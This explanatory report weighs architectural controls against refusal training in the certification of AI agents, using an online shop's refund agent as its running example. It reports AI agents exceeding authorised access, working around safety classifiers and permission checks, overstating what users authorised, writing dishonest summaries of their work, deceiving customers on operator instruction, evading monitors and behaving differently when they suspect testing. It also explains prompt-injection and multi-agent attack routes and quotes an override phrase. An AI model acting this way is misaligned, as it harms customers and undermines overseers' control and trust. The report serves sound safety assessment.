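# Should the certification of AI agents credit architectural controls over refusal training?

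## What certifying an AI agent means and which safeguards it can count

An AI agent is software in which an AI model chooses and carries out actions through tools, with few or no human approvals in between. Unlike a chatbot, which produces text for a person to read, an agent can send an email, change a database record or move money itself. Its mistakes can therefore do more damage, and a company that wants to use one may have to convince a regulator, a large customer or an insurer that the risk is acceptable. One way to do this is certification, in which an independent body checks the agent, or the company behind it, against written requirements and issues a certificate if it meets them.

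Developers have two broad ways to keep an agent from doing harm. Refusal training teaches the model to decline harmful requests and to ignore instructions from sources it should not obey. Architectural controls sit outside the model and limit what the agent can do, by withholding a permission, capping its spending or isolating its network. People disagree about how much each should count when someone decides whether an agent may run and on what terms.

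### The refund agent

One example of an AI agent is an online shop's customer-service agent, which reads customers' messages, looks up their orders and issues refunds. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) lists customer service first in its table of common agent types, with connections to a customer database, a ticketing system, a payment gateway and email or chat.

Suppose a fraudster writes in, gives a real buyer's name and order number, and asks for the refund to go to a new card because the old one has expired. The shop can rely on the model to refuse, since its developer trained it by rewarding it for declining requests of this kind, but the model may still approve this one. The shop can instead rely on the payment tool, which accepts an order number and an amount but has no field for a destination. The tool returns the money to the card that paid for the order,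 even if the fraudster persuades the model.

A more flexible version of the same control is a policy gate, a component that checks each proposed action against rules and blocks those that break them before they take effect. *LedgerAgent* (Uddin, Saeidi and colleagues, 2026) includes a record of a gate checking a refund in a simulated shop. A customer wanted to return a tablet and have the $989.70 refunded to a Mastercard. The shop allowed refunds only to the original payment method or to a gift card already on the customer's profile, and the customer had paid by gift card. The model had the rule in its instructions and had looked up the order, but it still offered the Mastercard refund, asked the customer to confirm, and tried to make the payment. The gate compared the destination with the order's payment history, blocked the payment and gave the model the reason. The customer complained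 but accepted a gift card refund.

The gate stopped the payment, but it checks only calls that change records, so it did not stop the agent from first telling the customer that the money would go to the Mastercard. This run does not show how often a model errs this way, because Uddin and colleagues picked it to illustrate their method and the simulated customer was mistaken rather than dishonest.

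*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) tested a stricter gate, whose decisions are mathematically proven to follow its rules, in simulated retail, airline and telecom service. Agents without the gate executed at least 33 calls that the rules forbade, and agents with it executed none. The proof holds only if the gate sees accurate records and every consequential call passes through it. It covers what the agent executes, not how the model reasons, and only the rules that someone has turned into code. When an AI model judged the conversations against the full written policy, it found a violation in 9.7% of them without the gate and 5.6% with it. The judge was one of the models under test, so these figures are rough.

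### The model, the system and the filter in between

The model is the trained network. The agent system is the model plus its tools, permissions, data, monitoring and human approvals. NIST, the US standards agency, gives a similar description in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), where an agent system is at least one generative model with "scaffolding software" that gives it tools. The EU's AI Act also distinguishes the two, stating that models are components of systems and not systems on their own. The Act has no legal category called "agent", but the European Commission cites that statement and advises that an agent will typically contain a general-purpose model and count as an AI system. The distinction is not always clear, and *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) notes that older definitions are hard to apply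 to current language models.

Nannini and colleagues point out that when an agent is built on somebody else's model, the regulator has two separate objects to consider, often with a different company responsible for each. For the refund agent, the AI developer did the refusal training, and the shop or its software supplier built the payment tool. An assessor who visits the shop can inspect the tool directly but may know the training only through the developer's documents and whatever tests the assessor can run.

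Some safeguards outside the model still depend on how the model behaves. NIST sorts safeguards into model-level controls, system-level controls and human oversight. Its examples of system-level controls include tool restrictions, which work whatever the model does, and prompt engineering (carefully written instructions to the model), which works only if the model follows the instructions.

AI-based filters are the case most likely to mislead an assessor. *guardscope* (2026) describes guardrails in which a dedicated AI model, such as Meta's Llama Guard, screens the main model's inputs and outputs. The shop could have one read every incoming message and block those that look like fraud. Such a filter sits outside the agent's model, and the shop can make sure that no message skips it. But its verdict is still a learned judgement about text, so it will sometimes be wrong. *What Can Be Enforced?*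 (2026) tested Llama Guard 3, a filter from 2024, and found that it caught 85% of a curated set of violations while wrongly blocking 9% of harmless cases. On prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material the agent reads, it caught 54% and wrongly blocked 10%. The paper's explanation is that the filter had learned to spot harmful content, a skill that carries over only partly to spotting actions that break an agent's rules. For example, it could miss a polite request to use a different card because the request contains nothing toxic.

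A newer filter would probably do better, but Bhattarai and Vu (2026) argue in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* that no improvement changes the type of failure. The filter reads text that the attacker wrote, so the attacker can keep rewording it until something gets through. The payment tool with no destination field does not read the attacker's text. For certification, an AI filter therefore needs a measured failure rate, just as refusal training does, even though it appears on the system side of the diagram.

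### Conformity assessment

ISO/IEC (2020), the vocabulary standard for conformity assessment, defines the term as "demonstration that specified requirements are fulfilled", where a specified requirement is a need or expectation that somebody has stated. An assessor can therefore certify that "no refund goes to a card other than the one used for payment" if a standard contains that sentence, but can't check that "the agent is safe" until someone defines what that means.

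The vocabulary sorts assessments by who carries them out:

- In a first-party assessment, the maker or owner of the thing does the checking and declares the result. If the refund agent's supplier hires a consultant to audit it on the supplier's behalf, that is still first-party.
- In a second-party assessment, someone with a user's interest does it, such as a retailer that audits the agent before buying it. ISO/IEC also place here regulators who act to protect consumers.
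- In a third-party assessment, the assessor is independent of the supplier and has no user's interest in the product.

ISO's *Conformity assessment* describes certification as written assurance from an independent body that a product, process, service or system meets specific requirements. ISO writes standards but does not certify anyone. Separate certification bodies do that, and accreditation bodies check the certifiers' competence.

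Independent assessment takes money and time, so not every product gets it. *U.S. Conformity Assessment System* sets out the American approach, in which an assessment should have more oversight and independence when the perceived risk of non-compliance is greater. CEN, the European standards body, is neutral about who does the assessment. Its *European Standards and conformity assessment* calls for documents worded so that a maker, a buyer or an independent body could each use them.

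Many well-known certificates cover how an organisation is managed, not what it makes. IAF and ISO's *Expected Outcomes for Accredited Certification to ISO 9001* (2010) states that ISO 9001, the most famous of these, sets requirements for a company's quality management system, "not for its products", and that holding the certificate does not imply that any product meets a standard. The AI equivalent is ISO/IEC 42001, which covers AI management systems, and IEC (2025) describes certification to it as a third-party assessment in the same sense. If the shop holds that certificate, an independent body has found that it has a suitable system for managing its AI. The certificate does not establish that the refund agent turns down fraudsters or that its payment tool lacks a destination field. A customer who sees "ISO certified" on the website could easily think the agent itself had been certified.

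Certifying the agent itself would be product certification, and the general framework for that is unfinished. ISO/IEC 42007, which gives guidance on designing certification schemes for AI systems, was still a draft in August 2026. DIN's *ISO/IEC DIS 42007* (2026) lists a public enquiry open until 3 November. An earlier working draft, BIS's *High-level framework and guidance for the development of conformity assessment schemes* (2024), would let a scheme combine product requirements for the AI system with management requirements for the organisation that uses it.

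Product certification can use several methods. ISO/IEC distinguish testing, which determines a characteristic by following a procedure, from inspection, which examines the object itself. To assess the model's refusals, a certifier mostly has to use testing, sending the model many fraudulent requests and counting how many it refuses. For the payment tool, a certifier can use both methods, first reading its code and permissions and then trying to send money to a stranger.

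### Who decides, and what credit means

A regulator decides what the law requires for an agent to enter the market or stay on it. In the EU, the provider of a high-risk AI system must first have risk management, logging and human oversight in place, according to the European Commission. Those rules probably would not apply to an ordinary refund agent. Nannini and colleagues list transparency and data protection duties for customer-service agents, and treat such agents as high-risk only if they feed into credit or insurance decisions.

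A certifier decides only whether the agent or the organisation meets the stated requirements, not whether using the agent is a good idea. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a private firm that certifies agents under its own standard, makes this point about its own product. Its *Response to Consultation*, sent in July 2026 to the Financial Stability Board, an international body for financial regulation, describes a hypothetical agent that attempts an unauthorised refund. In that example, the financial institution, not the assessor, decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

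An insurer's underwriting decision is whether to cover losses from the agent, at what price and on what conditions. The insurer can ask for a certificate, ignore one, or send its own questionnaire.

Other parties may attach their own consequences to certification. *Delegation Rights* (2026) proposes that online platforms lose the right to turn away certified agents without evidence. The proposed certificate would cover authorisation, revocation, rate limits, data minimisation, audit and incident response, but not refusal training.

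Credit is the reduction in assessed risk, required testing or premium that an assessor grants for a safeguard. If the refund tool can pay only the original buyer, a certifier might ask for fewer adversarial conversations about diverted refunds, and an insurer might charge less for refund fraud. A standard can also require a safeguard without giving credit for it. Credit makes sense only for a particular harm, so the restriction on the refund tool deserves credit against theft by diverted refund but not against the agent lying to customers.

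### Three answers in dispute

One answer is that certification should give most of the credit to architectural controls. Bhattarai and Vu of Los Alamos National Laboratory write about agents in scientific research and do not discuss certification, but their argument supports this answer. They hold that training can lower the rate of successful attacks but cannot guarantee that a forbidden action will not happen, so high-stakes uses need enforcement outside the model. *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion, arguing that whether a refund or a deletion is harmful depends on what authority the user granted and where the instruction came from, and that neither is visible in the text of the command. Supporters of this view accept that it has limits. Bhattarai and Vu concede that a user with permission to send emails can still send harmful ones, and *A Five-Plane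 Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) limits its controls to what an agent may do, not what someone induces the model to say.

Others start from that concession and argue that the model's behaviour must count as well, because an agent can do damage through actions it is allowed to take (harm within permission). NIST's list of agent risks includes the possibility that a model may pursue the wrong objective even when nobody has attacked or tampered with it. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026) gives examples from the refund desk. In one test, the operator instructs the agent never to admit that a refund was denied and to say that the request is with Finance, although nobody has sent it there. An agent that obeys deceives the customer without making a payment, so a lock on the payment tool would not prevent the deception.

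*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) found that agents exceeded the authority their users had given them at a rate of 19.8%, even in tasks that involved no direct harm. In *ManagerBench* (2025), many models chose harmful options to meet operational goals, although they rated the harm much as people did. These findings about models don't establish how much credit good behaviour should earn. *Learning When to Withdraw* (2026) treats good behaviour as only one component of the evidence and still calls for an external controller to validate actions independently.

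AIUC, which discloses a commercial interest in third-party assurance, takes the remaining position, that neither safeguard can earn credit in the abstract because only a configured deployment can. It argues that an assessment of the underlying model alone "cannot establish whether this configured deployment is appropriately controlled", and that a provider's certificates and model documentation are only inputs to the user's own checks. The assessment should cover the whole system within its operating envelope, meaning the tasks, tools, data, limits and environment it was approved for. In the refund example, AIUC would want to see the tool's authorisation settings, transaction limits and logs, and the results of an independent test that attempts unauthorised actions. If the shop later swapped the model or raised the refund limit, it would have to reassess the controls affected by the change.

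## How refusal training works and what robustness tests can show

An assessor can't verify refusal training by inspecting the finished network, so the evidence for it comes from how the developer trained the model and how the model behaves in tests.

### How a model learns to refuse

A language model begins as a network that predicts text, with no particular tendency to refuse anything. Given the fraudster's message, it continues with text that its training data makes likely, and an offer to take down the new card number is quite likely. Developers change this behavior in stages, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (Roitman, 2026) covers at textbook length.

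Developers usually start refusal training with supervised fine-tuning. People or other models write sample conversations that pair harmful requests with good replies. For the refund desk, the reply might explain that refunds can go only to the original card. The developer then adjusts the network to make replies like these more likely. This works well on requests that resemble the samples and less well on others. The samples also contain only good replies, so they give the model no direct signal about which replies are bad.

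Preference training supplies that signal. The model writes two replies to the same request, and a person or another model picks the better one. The developer uses many such choices to fit a reward model, a separate network that gives each reply a score r. Developers usually assume that a judge prefers reply A to reply B with probability 1/(1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). Equal scores then mean even odds, and a three-point lead means the judge picks A about 95% of the time. Reinforcement learning adjusts the main model towards replies with high scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. Direct preference optimisation skips the reward model and trains the main model on the pairs.

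The model learns whatever the scores reward, which may differ from what the developer wanted. If judges like replies that sound careful, the model can learn to sound careful. A model that refuses everything would look safe, but the shop couldn't use it, so developers measure both how often a model answers harmful requests and how often it refuses harmless ones. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released in September, reports that Astra handles harmful requests more safely than its predecessors and refuses fewer harmless ones.

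The developer of an agent has to score its actions as well as its words, because a model can refuse a refund request in writing and still issue the refund. OpenAI's tests of agents therefore grade both what the model did with its tools and its final message.

### Ranking instructions by source

The refund agent reads text from several sources, including the shop's instructions, the customer's messages and perhaps a courier's delivery note. Training it to refuse harmful requests does not teach it which of these sources to obey. For example, "Send a copy of the order to this address" is a routine instruction when it comes from the shop but an attack if it appears in a delivery note.

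To deal with this, developers train the model to rank instructions by their source, a ranking OpenAI calls the instruction hierarchy. Instructions from the company that runs the agent outrank the user's, and text in web pages, documents or tool results has no authority of its own. The training examples contain conflicting instructions from two sources, and the model is rewarded for following the right one. But the model still takes in everything as one stream of text, with markers to show where each part came from, so following the ranking is a learned habit that can fail. Some designs avoid relying on this habit by keeping untrusted text away from the component that chooses actions.

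Developers look for the failures by attacking their own models, which is called red-teaming. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an AI model trained through self-play to do this automatically. Such an attacker earns reward for messages that break the defending model, and the defender then trains on those messages. OpenAI built its attacker because human red-teaming could not keep up and because its latest models had already reached the ceiling on the common robustness tests.

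### Teaching the reasons behind rules

Newer training is also meant to teach a model why a rule exists. Anthropic trains its Claude models towards what it calls a constitution, a document describing the values it wants them to have. In one passage, Anthropic asks Claude to behave the same way whether or not it thinks it is being tested, and explains that the consequences may be real.

The hope is that a model that learns the reasons behind its rules will apply them to cases the rules missed. Suppose a model has learned that refunds go back to the original card because anyone can get hold of an order number. It might then hesitate when a fraudster asks for store credit on a newly opened account, even if no training example covered store credit. OpenAI's reasoning models work through a problem in text before they answer, and OpenAI says this helps them follow its policies and resist attempts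 to get round them.

An assessor cannot tell from the constitution whether a model has learned the reason for refusing or has only seen more examples. The only evidence is the model's behaviour on unfamiliar cases, so the assessor has to test the model on them.

### What a clean run of tests proves

A robustness test runs a set of attacks on the model and measures the share that succeed, called the attack success rate. Some developers instead publish the share that fail, so 99% robustness means a 1% attack success rate.

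The same model can get very different test results depending on the attacks, the number of attempts, the tools available and the filters around it. OpenAI ran its jailbreak tests, which use prompts designed to bypass a model's refusal training, without the classifiers that protect its products. That is the right way to judge the training alone, but an assessor of the whole agent would also want results with the classifiers on.

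Suppose a certifier sends the refund agent 5,000 fraudulent requests and it refuses every one. Its true failure rate could be zero, but it could also be a little higher, with some luck in the draw. If the model fails each time with probability p, and the tests are independent, the chance of n clean results in a row is (1 − p)^n. Statisticians conventionally look for the largest p that would still give a clean run 5% of the time:

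(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If an agent passes all 5,000 tests, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 0.06%, or 60 failures in 100,000 similar messages. A single failure among the 5,000 would raise the bound to about 0.095%. To lower it to one failure in 100,000, the certifier would need 300,000 tests with no failures. A certification scheme that sets a pass rate also needs to state the number of tests, because the upper bound after a perfect score on 50 tests is still about 6%.

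The bound covers only messages like the ones in the test. If the certifier's 5,000 requests were rewordings of ten basic tricks, they would amount to something closer to ten independent tests than 5,000. Developers' own test sets are not random samples of customers either. OpenAI builds some from conversations that earlier models handled badly, and warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic. An honest customer will probably see fewer failures than such a test suggests, but a determined fraudster may cause more.

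Test sets also become outdated. OpenAI's fixed set of jailbreaks came from attacker models that targeted earlier GPT models, so a newer model does better partly because the attacks were aimed at its predecessors. OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacker not used in the training, which makes the result more informative about new attacks.

### Attackers who try again

Most fraudsters will not give up after one refusal. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the attacker gets through at least once with probability

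1 − (1 − p)^k

A failure rate of 1% gives an attacker about a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts. If the agent that passed 5,000 tests had a true failure rate at the 0.06% bound, an attacker would have a 45% chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts. The shop can reduce this risk by locking accounts after a few refused requests, which lowers k, the number of attempts, without changing the model.

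Both formulas treat attempts as independent draws from the same pool, but an attacker who adapts does not draw at random. The attacker reads each refusal, changes the wording and tries again, so the fiftieth attempt may be far better than the first. Once a message works, the attacker can reuse it, perhaps on every other shop that runs the same model. A model that fails on 60 messages in 100,000 is therefore quite safe with customers who would never write those 60, but much less safe when someone is searching for them.

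Assuming independence can also overstate how often repeated attacks succeed. Suppose an attack always works in two of a test's ten scenarios and never in the other eight. The average success rate stays at 20% however many times the attacker tries, but the formula's estimate climbs towards 100%.

Both effects are usually present, so an assessor should directly measure how often attacks succeed after repeated attempts. OpenAI does this in its multi-turn jailbreak test, where the attacker can respond to the model's answers. When the attacker gets n attempts, the model passes only if it withstands all of them.

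### The figures from 2026

OpenAI tests resistance to prompt injection with automated attacks from its GPT-Red work and reports two scores. In the "direct" test, the user tries to override higher-ranking instructions. In the "indirect" test, the attack sits in third-party content, like the delivery note. GPT-6 Astra withstood 99.99% of direct attacks and 99.79% of indirect ones, the latter up from 96.23%. These scores are averages per query, so they don't measure resistance to many tries at the same target.

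The cheaper GPT-6 Sol did less well on indirect injection. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) takes that score from OpenAI's October update, which also gives Sol 99.99% on the direct test. If the two models' indirect tests are comparable, Sol fails about 14 times as often as Astra, at 2.87% against 0.21%. A company that switched from Astra to Sol would lose much of its protection against hidden instructions, and Sol's direct score would not show the loss.

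If every attempt were independent and succeeded at the published rate, an attacker's chance of at least one success would be:

| Model and type of attack | Rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, direct | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra, indirect | 0.21% | 2% | 19% | 88% |
| GPT-6 Sol, indirect | 2.87% | 25% | 95% | nearly 100% |

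These figures are calculated, and results from an older model show how far off they can be. VentureBeat reported results for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. When the model operated a computer through its screen without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. From that rate, the formula predicts 86% after ten attempts and almost 100% after 200, but the measured figure after 200 was 78.6%. With Anthropic's extra safeguards, it was 57.1%, which is still too high for certification.

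None of 200 attacks succeeded against the same model in a restricted coding environment, with no extra safeguards. If the attacks are treated as independent tests, that result is still consistent with a failure rate of up to 1.5%. A single score for the model is also of little use to an assessor, because a result from a coding tool can't be applied to a shop's agent that works through a web browser.

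Later Claude models resisted coding attacks better. Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy's summary of the system card for Claude Fable 5, gives a success rate of 0.41% for adaptive attacks, against 2.09% for Opus 4.8, with 200 attempts per scenario. An assessor would need to know what this rate measures before using it. If 0.41% is the share of scenarios in which an attack succeeded within 200 attempts, the model is very robust. If it is the share of individual attempts that succeeded, the formula puts the chance of a breach within 200 attempts at about 56%.

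Nearly all of these numbers come from the companies that sell the models. OpenAI also used the GPT-Red approach both to train Astra against injections and to test it, so the 99.79% may overstate how well the model resists an unfamiliar attacker. Outside tests help with this, and both developers have used an indirect prompt injection benchmark run by Gray Swan, a company that builds automated attack tools. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the lowest attack success rate yet on it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, describes Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model so far on the external benchmark. But the developers chose to take part and wrote up the results, so this is weaker evidence than a test that a certifier commissions and publishes whatever the outcome.

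Training against injection works and has improved quickly. But the published attack success rates are still above zero, and a busy agent reads many messages. At Astra's rate, 100,000 hostile documents like those in the test would produce about 210 successful attacks.

### Models that notice the test

As models have become more capable, they have more often suspected that they are being tested, and running more tests does not solve this problem. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Its good behaviour in those tests is therefore weaker evidence of how it would behave when it believes it is not being tested.

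Anthropic has tried to measure how often models act on the possibility that they are being tested, rather than just consider it. Its investigators used tools that read a model's internal activity, and a judge model scored each transcript from the company's internal audits. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the judge linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice the model made in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1.

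cheema's complaint is that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changes behaviour, in direction or in size. A model might behave better because it expects a grade. It might also behave worse, because it takes the customers and the money to be imaginary. Without that estimate nobody can correct the test results, and 5,000 clean tests that the model recognised as tests bound only its failure rate under test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

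This probably matters less for prompt injection than for cases where the model understands the situation and has to choose well, as when the operator tells the refund agent to lie about a denied refund. Resisting prompt injection depends largely on whether the model can tell an attack from ordinary text.

Evidence from real work is harder to dismiss on these grounds. Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1 and caught cases in which the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. These and a few similar cases made up less than 0.01% of monitored completions, and all were attempts to finish the user's task. That figure excludes anything the monitoring missed, and OpenAI found that Astra could sometimes evade its internal monitors when instructed to carry out sabotage.

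### The case for crediting the model's behaviour

A limit outside the model works best when someone can write down in advance what must not happen. That is easy for a rule like "No refund to a different card", but harder for much of what a good customer-service agent does. Suppose a customer asks for a refund to the original card, as the rules allow, but mentions that a former partner now controls that account. The payment tool would send the money anyway, whereas a well-trained model could detect the problem and pass the case to a person.

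Architectural controls have more trouble preventing lies, because a lie is just another message. When Sankar and colleagues tested a proven gate, an AI judge still found some policy violations. A shop can add rules or have staff read more of the messages, but only the model's own judgement can prevent misconduct that no rule covers and no person reviews. The best reason to give the model credit is that, for some harms, its judgement is the only safeguard an assessor can count.

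Training seems able to change this kind of behaviour. After an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI built an evaluation that gives a model difficult or impossible tasks and checks whether it exceeds what it is allowed to do. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol exceeded its limits in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none. In a simulation on more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks, Astra was flagged for serious misbehaviour about half as often as GPT-5.6 Sol. Digital Applied's summary reports a similar result for honesty. Claude Fable 5 wrote dishonest summaries of coding work 4.6% of the time, against 65.2% for the older Sonnet 4.6, a drop that permission settings could not have produced.

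The zero failures in OpenAI's evaluation should be treated with caution, like the result of any test without failures, since 300 such cases would still be consistent with a failure rate of 1%. OpenAI added a note to the Astra card in September that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. It describes alignment as its "primary lever" against misbehaviour, but it also uses monitoring. In an account of Astra's release, OpenAI lists trained refusals as one layer of its protection against cyber abuse, alongside classifiers and later detection.

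Amo Alonso and Pavone (2026) argue in *Controllable AI* that training cannot by itself certify behaviour that depends on context. Safe behaviour, they argue, depends on the user, the task and the surroundings at the moment of use, and no training procedure can list all of these in advance. They propose controllers that monitor the model as it runs and correct it.

Refusal training offers no guarantee. But the people who write a policy gate's rules cannot list every situation in advance, and the gate does nothing about a case its rules leave out. Astra's results against attackers it had not trained on suggest that a model has some chance of handling an unfamiliar case well. That is a reason to count the model's behaviour as a measured rate of particular harms, with an upper bound, and not as a promise that they will never happen.

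The rate also applies to only one version of the model. Amo Alonso and Pavone note that small changes to a network's weights can undo its alignment, so a shop that fine-tunes the model on its own support chats can't assume that the developer's results still hold. A new release can also do worse in some respects. Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 less likely than earlier models to ignore explicit constraints, but somewhat more likely than Opus 5 to accept unverifiable claims of authorisation. It was also more likely than recent Claude models to follow an operator's instruction to state something false when it judged the harm to be low. These two weaknesses matter most at the refund desk, so a shop that upgraded for the better overall scores would have to test for both again.

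## How architectural controls work and what they guarantee

The shop's payment tool works the same way whichever model calls it, so an assessor who has examined the tool doesn't have to re-examine it when the shop upgrades the model. How much the assessor can conclude from the examination depends on where the control acts between the model's decision and the payment, and on what information the control has at that point.

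### One refund, from proposal to payment

Suppose the fraudster has persuaded the refund agent, and the model decides to send $180 to the new card.

The model cannot move money itself. It writes a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and fills in its arguments, and ordinary software carries it out. The shop chooses which tools exist. If the only payment tool has no destination field, the model cannot request a payment to the new card. This protection weakens if the shop connects more tools than the task needs. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security teams, warns that a connector that can only read data today may gain the ability to change it after an update. An agent with both a command line and an open network connection can also bypass the limits on its other tools.

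The call reaches the payment system with a credential, such as an access token, which determines what the system will accept. Least privilege means giving an agent only the access its task needs, so the refund agent's credential should work only for refunds. OpenAI recommends credentials that expire quickly, cover one task and stay out of the text the model reads. If the agent uses a manager's login, it can do anything the manager can. Even a narrow credential can allow too much. In one of OpenAI's examples, an agent that processes invoices notices that a software subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it. The vendor and the amount may be within its limits, but nobody authorised it to enter into a contract.

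The policy gate can allow the call, block it or hold it for a person. Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway* (2025), a draft specification for a gate between agents and their tools, sets the order of the checks. The gate refuses any tool on a deny list, then any tool missing from the allow list. It sends sensitive calls for approval, checks how many calls the agent has left, and then lets the call through. If a component hits an error, the gate must refuse the call, which engineers call failing closed. But the draft treats an empty allow list as permission for every tool that is not on the deny list. If an organization leaves both lists empty, the gate blocks very little, so an assessor has to read the settings as well as the design. *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate with a safer default, which refuses a call when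 no rule covers it.

Some rules depend on facts that are not in the agent's call. A gate can check the order number and the refund amount, but not whether the customer has sent the tablet back. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) proposes that the agent collect signed statements from independent sources, each tied to one action and valid for a short time. For example, the warehouse could sign a statement that the parcel has arrived. The gate can verify the signature but not the contents of the parcel, and the facts may still change between the signature and the payment.

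Enforcing a spending cap requires only the amount of each refund and a running total. If the shop allows at most $200 per refund and 50 refunds a day, the agent can't refund more than $10,000 a day, however badly the model behaves. Limiting only the number of refunds wouldn't cap spending. The budget in Microsoft's draft counts calls, so on its own it would treat a $5 refund and a $5,000 refund alike.

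Network isolation lets the agent's software contact only computers on an approved list. If the agent follows a hidden instruction to upload the customer database to an attacker's server, the connection fails because that server is not on the list. The data can still leak through an approved destination, such as the shop's own email service.

For large refunds, the shop may also require human approval. A reviewer reads a description of the proposed action and approves or rejects it. OpenAI advises showing the reviewer the action's effect, the affected resource and the destination, because the reviewer can judge little from a familiar tool's name. Approval comes too late to prevent some harms. For example, blocking an email doesn't undo the agent's earlier reading of private records.

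Finally, the log records the call, the decision and the result. The shop can use it to tell a payment that the gate blocked from one that went through, but the log doesn't stop any calls itself. The log that Joshi and colleagues designed also stores a fingerprint of the rules in force, so an investigator can find out which version applied.

### The reference monitor

Security engineers have had a standard test for enforcement components since 1972, when James Anderson described the reference monitor in a study for the US Air Force. A reference monitor checks every attempt by a program to use a protected resource. Anderson set three requirements: the system must always invoke it, it must be tamper-proof, and it must be small enough to analyse and test completely.

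To find out whether the refund system always invokes the gate, an assessor looks for another route to the money, such as a database password that lets the agent mark an order as refunded without calling the payment tool. To check whether the gate can be tampered with, the assessor finds out who can change its rules. A coding agent that can edit its own configuration files might fail here even if its gate has no bugs. The size requirement favours simple controls, such as a payment tool with no destination field, because an engineer can read every line of their code. Nobody can check the billions of learned numbers in an AI filter that way.

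*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) argues that every external effect of an agent passes through a tool call, so it places its gate there. That works for payments and emails, but less well for the agent's replies to customers.

### Deterministic, statistical and human controls

A deterministic control gives the same answer whenever it gets the same input. A statistical control, such as an AI filter or an AI monitor that watches the agent's actions, relies on a learned judgement that is sometimes wrong. A human control relies on a person's attention. An assessor can make a different claim about each:

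| Kind of control | Example at the refund desk | Claim it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | Payment tool without a destination field | The action cannot happen, if the rule, records and code are right and there is no other route |
| Statistical | AI filter that reads incoming messages | The control catches a measured share of cases like those in the test |
| Human | Staff approval of large refunds | A person with this information and workload had a chance to stop the action |

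Some deterministic controls don't support the strong claim. Microsoft's draft includes a scanner that searches tool results for phrases such as "ignore previous instructions". It always returns the same result for the same text, but an attacker can get round it, like an AI filter, by rewording the instruction. Rewording doesn't get round a rule that compares a refund's destination with the original card. An assessor should therefore ask what a rule examines before accepting the word "deterministic" on a supplier's data sheet.

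OpenAI gives similar advice about AI reviewers, which it calls advisory checks. It says they can flag ambiguous cases and recommend escalation, but should never be the only protection against an effect that must not happen automatically. OpenAI sells models, so it has little reason to exaggerate the need for limits outside the model.

### Keeping untrusted text away from decisions

Filters try to recognise hostile text. Another approach lets the agent process hostile text but keeps it away from the component that chooses actions. The best-known design of this kind is CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind published in 2025. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how CaMeL works and proposes an extension.

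CaMeL uses two models. The privileged model receives the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out, but never receives what the tools return. The quarantined model extracts information from that material, but has no tools. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls.

Suppose a user asks the agent to find Bob's email address in a chat channel and tell him about a meeting. The privileged model writes a program with three steps: read the channel, have the quarantined model extract the address, and send the message. An attacker has posted an instruction in the channel to forward all its contents. The instruction may fool the quarantined model, but that model can't forward anything, and the program has no forwarding step.

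The attacker can still post a false address for Bob. The three steps would then run as planned and send the message to the attacker. To prevent this, the interpreter labels every value with its source and with who may read it, and checks the labels against rules before each tool call. A rule against sending messages to addresses from untrusted sources would stop the attack, but it would also block the legitimate task, since Bob's real address came from the same channel.

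CaMeL checks these rules one call at a time. CaMeLoT, the extension by Nikolaou and colleagues, checks the whole program before any tool runs, so it can enforce rules about order, such as "no refund before the return is confirmed". It simplifies loops cautiously, so it can reject some safe programs.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL with several agents working together. It adapted AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks with hidden attacks, and ran 949 attacked tasks for each model and each defence. With no defence, attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against GPT-4.1 and 24.6% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, both 2025 models. When every agent used CaMeL, the rates fell to 0.5% and 0.4%.

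The remaining attacks all got through because one agent included untrusted text in a request that another agent trusted. In one demonstration, an agent read a database of job applicants, a coordinating agent summarised the result, and a third agent sent the summary to a colleague. An attacker had planted in the database an instruction to email the data to an outside address. CaMeL kept the instruction away from the privileged models of the first two agents. But the coordinator put the summary into its request to the third agent, which treated the whole request as trusted and sent the email.

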